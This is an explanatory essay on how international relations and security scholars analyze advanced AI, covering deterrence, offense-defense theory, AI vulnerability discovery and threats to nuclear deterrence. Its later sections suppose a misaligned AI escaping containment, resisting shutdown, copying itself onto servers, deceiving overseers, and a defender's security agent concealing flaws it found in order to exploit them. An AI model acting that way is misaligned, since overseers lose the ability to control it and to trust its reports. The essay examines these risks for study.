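# How international relations and security studies scholars analyze advanced AI

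## Who studies AI as a security problem, and with what ideas

International relations (IR) is the academic study of how states and other actors deal with one another when no authority stands above them. Security studies is the part of IR that examines war, force and threats to states, and researchers pursue it in think tanks and war colleges as well as universities. Both fields developed through the study of armies, alliances and, after 1945, nuclear weapons. In the past decade, a growing number of researchers in these fields have begun to study artificial intelligence (AI), at first its military uses, such as autonomous weapons, and lately the prospect of AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. Legislatures and defense ministries ask them for advice about such AI, so it matters which ideas they use and where those ideas came from.

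### The people and their institutions

University scholars write mostly for other scholars. They publish in peer-reviewed journals, where an article often takes a year or more to appear, and they argue from diplomatic history, statistics on past wars and formal models of bargaining. Their ideas can last for decades, and writers on an AI race still use those that Jervis (1978) set out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The academic literature on AI itself is young. Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *AI IR*, call it "thriving yet still fragmented", and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that it deals overwhelmingly with AI that works only in particular domains.

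Specialists in strategic studies ask the narrower question of how force, or the threat of it, serves political ends. Many of them teach officers, and they reason from campaigns, doctrine and the history of military innovation. Their professional outlets allow more speculation than academic journals do. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to surpass human ability within a decade, predicts that it will immediately and totally disrupt strategic thought, and proposes a new philosophy of war to cope with the disruption.

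Think-tank analysts write for officials, and often at their request. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), for example, is a study that RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, did for the US Army. It draws from the scholarly literature 16 factors that seem to decide whether a state can deter attacks on its allies. The researchers coded 39 cases since 1945 against five leading criteria, studied four episodes in depth, including West Berlin and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and ended with advice on defending the Baltic states.

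Nobody can do the same for AI that matches or exceeds human ability, because there are no past cases to code. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes a world where such AI is imminent or already exists, and calls its method "informed speculation". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes scenario exercises that RAND has run. These exercises are much better evidence of how participants react to an imagined breakthrough than of what a real one would do.

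Think tanks publish quickly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a joint volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, came out in September 2025 and cites an article from that July. Its editors checked the spelling, edited lightly for consistency and otherwise printed the papers as submitted. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* announces a newsletter to run alongside RAND's longer studies, apparently because even this pace was too slow for the debate.

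Serving officials publish least under their own names. Outsiders learn their thinking from strategy documents, speeches and hearings, and cannot check any classified intelligence behind it. Former officials publish much more. Jim Mitre, for example, worked on strategy and scenarios during more than a decade at the Department of Defense before he moved to RAND, according to his biography in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), the record of a talk he gave. Analysts and former officials both write for policy magazines, where the usual evidence is historical analogy. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), an essay for the *Foreign Affairs* website, begins with the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as events that each upset a president's plans.

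The groups overlap a great deal. The RAND and Pennsylvania volume brings together professors, a RAND analyst and an AI policy specialist, and Mitre and Predd list technologists, diplomats, economists and philosophers among the people in RAND's project on the subject. Computer scientists sometimes write for security audiences too, as Bengio did in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, written for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy program with a national security audience.

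### Ideas about states

In IR, "anarchy" means that there is no government over governments, not that there is chaos. A court can make a landlord return a tenant's deposit, but no higher authority can make a state comply with a treaty it has broken.

Jervis explains the consequences with a story from the philosopher Rousseau. If a group of hunters all hold their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag, so none has a motive to cheat. The hunt can still fail because each hunter has to wonder whether another has misunderstood the plan, will lose his self-control when he sees a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the group. Voicing these doubts gives the others more reason to leave first. States are worse off than the hunters because a government content with the status quo cannot bind its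 successors to feel the same way.

States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. By contrast, Jervis notes, a person can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Buying a heavy car is a closer comparison, because it protects the driver in a crash but endangers people in small cars, some of whom then buy heavy cars too. In Jervis's main example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut other countries off from their colonies. Germany then built its own fleet, which the British took to be aimed at them.

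The severity of the security dilemma depends on how much a state would lose if it trusted a rival who then cheated. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would almost certainly be catastrophic if the Soviets built the bomb first. The current debate over racing to build advanced AI is much like that one.

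The balance of power is how military and economic strength is spread among states. The phrase also refers to the tendency of states to arm or form alliances against any state that is growing too strong. Board game players do something similar when they join forces against whoever is about to win.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by changing what the attacker expects from it. Deterrence by denial makes the attack look likely to fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares it to fitting a car with an anti-theft device and leaving nothing valuable on the seat, so that a thief goes elsewhere. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens severe consequences afterwards, like a shop sign that promises to prosecute shoplifters. Mazarr and colleagues report that some classic theorists think denial is more persuasive, since a rival can see defenses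 but has to guess whether a threat of punishment is sincere. Most real strategies combine the two. Threats can also backfire, because a frightened government may see them as one more reason to attack. In the cases Mazarr and colleagues examined, aggressors seemed to act out of desperation more often than opportunism.

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to grow stronger and would rather fight now, on better terms than it expects to get later. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later", and quotes Bismarck's verdict that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". Levy distinguishes it from preemption, in which a state would rather avoid war altogether but strikes because it believes an attack on itself is imminent. German leaders in 1914 reasoned preventively when they feared that by 1917 they could no longer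 win a war against Russia and France together. Israel followed the same logic in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in a single strike.

### Ideas about AI

Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or spotting ships in satellite images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far outperforms them on nearly all. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. Today's large language models already work well beyond any single domain, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers believe AGI has arrived.

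Authors define AGI differently. Rendall and colleagues measure it against the most competent humans. The CNAS analysts require only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The editors of the RAND and Pennsylvania volume let each contributor choose a definition, and one of them, the political scientist James Fearon, uses "AGI" for everything from existing language models to superintelligence.

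The loose definition of AGI affects policy advice. In RAND's exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed it would give a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Strategists who disagree about policy may therefore have different ideas of what AGI is.

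Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for hostile ends, such as a criminal who gets a chatbot to help write malware. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Rendall and colleagues trace it to the way developers train these systems. Training rewards behavior, but the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also largely don't know why a trained system behaves well, so a system that acts well in tests may act differently in use. To show that misalignment can cause harm without malice, they quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

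Loss of control goes beyond misalignment. It means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control, or can do so only with great difficulty or harm. A misaligned system that its operators notice and switch off is a fault. It becomes a loss of control when they can no longer switch it off, perhaps because it has copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to leave it on.

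### Five problems

In February 2025 Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd published a list of five national security problems that AGI could create. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. The list is a good overview of the dangers that security specialists consider.

1. Decisive new weapons. AGI might suddenly give one state a capability that rivals cannot answer. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back by the same means.
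2. Shifts in the balance of power. Here no single weapon matters so much as who puts AGI to use widely and well. Mitre points out that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it. AGI could change the contest between forces that hide and forces that search, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones.
3. Non-experts making weapons of mass destruction. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step to people who could not have worked it out. Mitre grants that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it, but adds that AI agents may start to help with the building as well.
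4. Artificial entities with their own agency. An AGI might get out of the systems meant to contain it, operate across the internet and make decisions with far-reaching consequences. If it is misaligned, it might resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goals.
5. Strategic instability. The race for AGI could bring on a conflict before anyone has built it. What governments believe about a rival's progress could matter as much as the progress itself, and a mistaken belief could set off a preemptive attack or an arms buildup.

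In four of Mitre and Predd's five problems, people control the AI, and the danger comes from what they do with it or fear from one another. Strategists already have ideas for most of these: deterrence for the first, the balance of power for the second, and the security dilemma and preventive war for the fifth. The third, misuse, resembles older worries about terrorism and the spread of weapons. The AI itself is an actor only in the fourth. The proportion is similar in other lists. Misalignment and loss of control are one of the five mechanisms by which the CNAS analysts expect AGI to affect US-China rivalry, and one of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in an AI race, along with falling behind and war. Even when the problem is listed, it may get little attention. Fearon goes through all five of Mitre and Predd's problems but says he has no "considered views" on the fourth.

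The problems are also hard to address separately. According to NSI, Mitre warned in his talk that progress on one could make another worse. Racing is the clearest example. A government that rushes to get the decisive weapon before its rival adds to the instability, and Rendall and colleagues argue that rushing also diverts time and money from safety research, which makes the fourth problem more likely.

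Some older ideas may apply more widely than their originators intended. Rendall and colleagues note that the usual arguments that advanced AI will seek power resemble neorealism, the IR theory in which states look to their own power because anarchy leaves them no one else to rely on. They also describe a security dilemma between people and machines: people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each side has a reason to move first. But deterring an opponent requires knowing something about what it wants. Mazarr and colleagues found the aggressor's motives to be the first and in some ways the decisive variable, and they were studying governments, which leave archives, speeches and a record of past wars. Motives are much harder to judge in an AI system whose reasons even its developers cannot read. It is therefore an open question whether expertise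 about states and weapons carries over to dangers that come from AI systems themselves.

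## Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Offense-defense theory is a good first test of whether expertise about weapons carries over to AI, because it deals with how technology makes states more or less afraid of one another. The theory starts from the security dilemma, which Jervis saw was severe in some periods and barely mattered in others. He attributed much of the difference to two variables.

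### Jervis's four worlds

One variable is the offense-defense balance, or how easy attacking is relative to defending. Jervis was thinking mainly of land war, so for him offense has the advantage when a state can more easily destroy its neighbor's army and take its territory than defend its own. He divides the balance into the relative cost of offensive and defensive forces and the advantage of striking first. If a state can offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defenses, arms races tend to die down, because each side can restore its safety by spending less than its rival did. If striking first brings a big advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

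The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns can keep an army out but can't be used to invade another country. When states can protect themselves with such defenses, peaceful governments can recognize one another and get some warning if a neighbor starts buying tanks instead. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

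| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states that only want safety behave like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars | A mild security dilemma: states can be fairly safe with forces about equal to their rivals' |
| **Offense and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

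Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to the mild dilemma. He uses Europe before 1914 to illustrate two of the other worlds. Given the technology of the time, France and Germany could both have made their borders nearly impregnable, and the continent could have been doubly stable. But their leaders believed that offense had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, so they acted as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world, and did as much harm as if they had.

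### Where AI fits

AI has no single place in this table, because it could help both the defenders of a computer network and the attackers of an aircraft carrier. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so it often makes more sense to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose military effects depend on organizations, culture and doctrine as well as engineering.

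Observers mostly can't tell offensive AI from defensive AI, because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same system serves both purposes. A model that finds flaws in code can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Jervis quotes the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". This was an overstatement for the weapons of the 1930s, since a fort can't be used to invade, but an AI equivalent of a fort is hard to think of. The owner of a general-purpose model can switch it from defense to attack by typing a different instruction, and the data center would look the same in a satellite photograph either way.

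Most AI therefore belongs in the row of the table where offense and defense look alike. In that row, the world is doubly dangerous if attackers have the advantage, but the security dilemma is only mild if defenders do.

### Objections to the theory

Scholars have argued for decades about what the offense-defense balance is and whether anyone can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as what an attacker would have to spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent. They think critics have exaggerated the difficulty of measuring it. That may be right for land war, but a cyberattack takes no territory and can succeed partly or by luck. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain that some versions of the ratio also tacitly assume that if $3 million of attacking forces just beats $1 million of defenses,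 then $6 million must just beat $2 million, which is not guaranteed.

Forecasts of the offense-defense balance have a poor record. Most analysts before the First World War failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defense. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defender's advantage, but later ones cast doubt on this. Jervis, writing five years after the war, felt unable to make a firm judgment even with a real war to study. Analysts of AI face the added difficulty that the systems they assess may be out of date within months.

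Others doubt that the balance matters in the way Jervis thought. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a dispute between defensive realists, who think a state can sometimes infer a rival's intentions from the forces it chooses, and offensive realists, who think this is hopeless because aggressors have every reason to mislead. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also challenges the assumption that states become steadily worse off as offense gains. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst in the middle, where they have to arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but short and less costly. So even if scholars measured AI's effect on the balance correctly, they could still disagree about whether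 it made the world safer.

### More of everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask a narrower question that is easier to answer: what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both get more of what they already have? Their shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), uses dreadnoughts to distinguish this kind of change from the introduction of a new form of force. These battleships were a new form of force when they first appeared, and the effects of such changes are hard to predict because people work out the tactics by trial and error. The Anglo-German race to build more of them was a change in quantity. AI will bring both kinds of change, but much of the change will be in quantity, since another copy of a program costs very little.

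Equal increases in attacking and defending forces do not always cancel out. A wall that covers half of a border is almost useless, because an attacker can walk around it. Doubling its length closes the border and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe find something similar in a simple model of invasion. When both armies are small, extra troops mainly help the attacker, who can mass them at a thinly held point. When both are large, the defender can hold every point in strength.

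They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. In their formula, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker can expect to find A and the defender D. The expected number of zero-days is then A × (N − D) / N, until one side has found every flaw.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share f of them. The attacker finds 100 × f flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − f of these, so the attacker has 100 × f × (1 − f) left to use.

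- At f = 0.1 the attacker finds ten flaws, the defender has fixed one of them, and 9 remain.
- At f = 0.5 the attacker finds fifty, the defender has fixed half of them, and 25 remain.
- At f = 0.9 the attacker finds ninety, the defender has fixed 81 of them, and 9 remain.

When attackers and defenders improve equally, the attacker can gain an advantage at first and then lose it, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce it: a defender who fully covers a point stops any attack there; with enough investment, the defender can cover every point; with less investment, the defender leaves gaps the attacker can find; and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

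Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship has one interceptor for each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target. About one missile gets through if the attacker fires 10, and about 100 get through if it fires 1,000. The ship can't prevent this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might prevent it, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from sure.

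### What the software evidence shows

AI systems have become very good at finding software flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 percent, according to the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, lists 23,019 suspected flaws that the model found in more than 1,000 open-source projects, including 6,202 that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed about 90 percent as real.

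In the illustration, f would then already have risen a good way. But the illustration assumes that a defender who finds a flaw has fixed it, and that assumption fits the evidence worst. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked the company to slow down. Most of the usual 90-day period for repairs had yet to run, however, and some patches go unannounced. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who had earlier suggested that tools would one day find and patch every flaw in a program, was suspicious of the data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, he objected that the company was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details.

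The result depends heavily on how many flaws defenders patch. If they fix only a share p of the flaws they find, the attacker has 100 × f × (1 − p × f) left. With p at one half, the three results become 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5, and the number keeps rising as f increases. In this version, getting better at finding flaws can favor defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. With p at 75 out of 530, the attacker at f = 0.9 has about 79 flaws to use, compared with 9 if defenders fix everything they find.

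Patching is much faster when the code's owners make the repairs themselves. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and business customers of Anthropic's security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler 2026) reports November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking systems.

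Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed, and attack everyone who hasn't updated. Google's analysts think AI may be speeding this up. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that they counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase to fast attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". A flaw may therefore be most dangerous just after the defender has found and fixed it, which is the opposite of what happens in the model.

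Unequal access also changes the results. If defenders find 90 of the 100 flaws and attackers find 50, attackers have 5 left to exploit. If those numbers are reversed, attackers have 45. Anthropic's restricted release was an attempt to give defenders that kind of lead. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organizations in June 2026. CNAS notes that Anthropic released a restricted version of the model to the public that same month, which ended the exclusive head start after about two months. Defenders may also be slower to use the tools they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, which holds back hospitals and power companies that need reliability but doesn't hold back criminals.

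Old systems are the worst case, because there may be nobody looking for their flaws or able to install a fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about "trailing-edge" organizations, which lag behind in security. For them the defender's share stays near zero while the attacker's rises. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe one person using a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program four days after two of its flaws became public. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, and they broke into 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

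Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also rests on the assumption that no new flaws appear, which favors the defender. But AI helps people write more software, and the policy analyst Andrew Lohn expects defenders to have more products to protect, and more complex ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which favors the attacker. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show helps the defender. In the extreme case, the attacker finds nothing that the defender hasn't already found.

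The evidence so far looks like the early part of the curve, with attackers gaining, though by less than the number of discovered flaws might suggest. Hendrix and Faler cite a count of over 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total, while Google's count of exploited flaws was running about two-thirds above the 2025 rate. The feared surge in break-ins may not be happening, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the volume of patches has peaked. Firefox shows that a well-staffed defender can get far along the curve with a single product, but there is little sign yet that the software industry as a whole will follow.

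### Biological weapons

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their four conditions help explain why biology is a harder case for defenders. Attackers can certainly find gaps, but it is much less clear that defenders can ever cover every point. A program has a finite number of flaws, and a company can patch a billion devices overnight. Defenders have no comparable list of possible pathogens to work through, and a vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and then people have to agree to take it. If AI made both sides better at biology, attackers might keep the early advantage for a long time.

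Defenders have some advantages against biological attacks. Someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and could fail or be noticed while acquiring any of them, whereas a software attacker can do everything from a keyboard. Some protections, such as clean indoor air and good masks, also work against many pathogens, so defenders don't have to guess which one is coming.

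Public evidence for biology is much thinner than for software, where researchers can count flaws and break-ins every month. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory saw early signs that small groups could use AI to work toward making pathogens able to cause a pandemic, but no sign that AI yet let such groups threaten a whole society. They suggest a civil defense system that could distribute countermeasures quickly, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear. They consider the other main defense, limits on AI models, brittle. Biology could therefore be the field where AI helps attackers most, but nobody can yet track the trend as they can with software.

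### When the attacker is the AI

The attackers discussed so far have been people or states using AI. Generous and colleagues also consider a rogue AI as "a novel class of threat actor". They cite research in which models deceived the people overseeing them and showed some potential to copy themselves onto rented servers. They think such a system might be impossible to deter.

Offense-defense theory applies better here than deterrence does because it doesn't depend on the attacker's motives. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, A measures only how many flaws the attacker can find. An AI that had escaped onto the internet and had to break into servers to keep running would face the same 100 flaws as a criminal, and the same patches would stop both. Cost ratios also still apply. The AI would have to steal or pay for computing power, so anything that made break-ins more expensive would slow it down.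 General hardening, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs, helps whether or not defenders know what is attacking them.

Offense-defense theory works much less well if the AI is already inside the system being defended. For Jervis, the essence of defense is keeping the other side out of your territory. But companies give AI agents passwords, access to their code and permission to act, so a misaligned agent may not need to break in. If it doesn't, better protection against intruders won't help.

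The calculation also changes if the defenders' own AI system is the attacker. Suppose they rely on it alone to find their flaws, and it finds 90 of the 100, reports 80 and conceals 10. It can exploit those 10 until someone else discovers them, and making it better at finding flaws doesn't reduce that number. The formula assumed that the two sides searched independently, but here one system searches for both. Defenders could recover some independence by having people or a separately trained system check the work. A cost ratio also means little when the defender pays for the attacker's chips and electricity.

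Defenders also cannot easily tell which kind of system they have. Between states, the same tool can serve attack or defense, but a government at least knows which tools are its own. A company with a misaligned security agent may not know that it has an opponent. Intelligence agencies' long experience with trusted employees who turned out to be working for someone else is probably a better guide to this problem than the study of borders and armies.

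## Can AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Offense has long had the advantage between nuclear powers in one respect, because no country can reliably stop a large salvo of nuclear missiles from destroying its cities. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, restrains these states. A country with this capability can destroy its enemy's cities even after losing every battle.

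In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, a state like that would have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they don't make invading North Korea any safer and haven't persuaded the Kim regime to give up its own. Fearon draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that the size of the explosion matters less than a state's ability to hit its enemy's population without first defeating its army.

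Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skillful side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the prize, and Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than anyone else cares about removing him. Such conflicts are still dangerous, because both sides may accept a high risk of nuclear war over something like Berlin or Taiwan. But an economic boom or a swarm of superb drones would not let the leader in AI overrun a nuclear-armed rival. AI would have to take away the rival's second strike, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

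Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three ways to undo nuclear deterrence in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, cut the communications that would carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival fires back.

### Finding and destroying hidden forces

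Strategists call an attack that eliminates a rival's entire arsenal a "splendid first strike". Missile silos stay in one place, so the hard part is finding the weapons that move. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and Britain keeps its whole deterrent on submarines.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) makes the boldest recent case that AI could expose nuclear weapons carried by submarines and trucks. Pimpale thinks these weapons have been protected by the cost of finding them rather than by physics. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers in orbit might detect a stationary one up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it, while the same radar satellites looked for trucks. Enough satellites and drones to do this would be prohibitively expensive today,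 but Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for whichever country leads in AI. He also cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on the growing accuracy of missiles. An attacker who could aim to within a few meters could use very small warheads. Pimpale thinks these would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, making leaders less reluctant to strike.

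The tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. In the accounts he uses, from two rocket companies, research, development and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, production would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Some of that reduction is plausible. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and much of the difference is design and testing. But production costs also include welding, assembly and materials.

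Winter-Levy points out that the search for submarines covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that seawater blocks radar, and that nuclear submarines are quiet enough to have collided with one another underwater. The attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defenders also have many cheap ways to respond. Navies can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. On land, armies can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks and drive the real ones faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker who finds a truck still has to send its location to a weapon, and the truck may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. One colleague of Fearon's suggests that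 if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes a "fog-of-war machine" that would splice fake images into satellite feeds, and underwater drones that would behave like real submarines.

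Defenders don't always adapt in time, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviets were slow to respond, though the Navy never came close to being able to destroy all their submarines at once. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than rivals can adjust. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites going up, but they might not notice if the attacker got much better at analyzing data it already collects. Software improvements could therefore be more dangerous than Pimpale's giant construction projects.

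### Disabling command and control

An attacker could also try to stop the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links that leaders use to learn of an attack and direct a response. The American network has more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 by the Modern War Institute's.

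Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. In the attacker's best case, malware would blind the warning system or delay orders long enough for other forces to hunt down the trucks and submarines. Even Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but he expects AI-discovered flaws to help them confuse or slow those systems. AI has already found many flaws in ordinary software, so present evidence gives more reason for concern about cyberattack than about the other routes.

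The standard defense is an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. Fearon recommends stricter air gaps, along with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Air gaps can fail; the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. But an intruder who gets in has to remain undetected, and a government that discovers malware in its nuclear network may conclude that an attack has begun. Fearon also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with strikes or overthrow the government.

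Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same situation. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it passed launch authority to local commanders.

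### Near-perfect missile defense

Pimpale compares the two sides' costs much as offense-defense theorists do. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, buying more interceptors would make sense. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them in orbit, similar to Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that proved too expensive.

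The shield would only have to stop the warheads that survived a first strike. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, the strike destroys 95 percent of them, and the shield stops 90 percent of the rest. On average, 15 warheads survive the strike and one or two reach their targets. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none gets through is about 22 percent.

The rival can make those percentages much worse for the attacker. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, some missiles can maneuver in flight, and submarines can fire from unexpected directions. Winter-Levy adds that AI would have to learn to recognize decoys using data that rivals have strong reason to falsify, for instance by staging misleading missile tests. He also cites an estimate that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

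Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. These methods would preserve deterrence, but a world where governments hide bombs in one another's cities is much more dangerous than one where they keep them on submarines.

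### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets and AI gives it a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent against each target, or one miss in 2,000.

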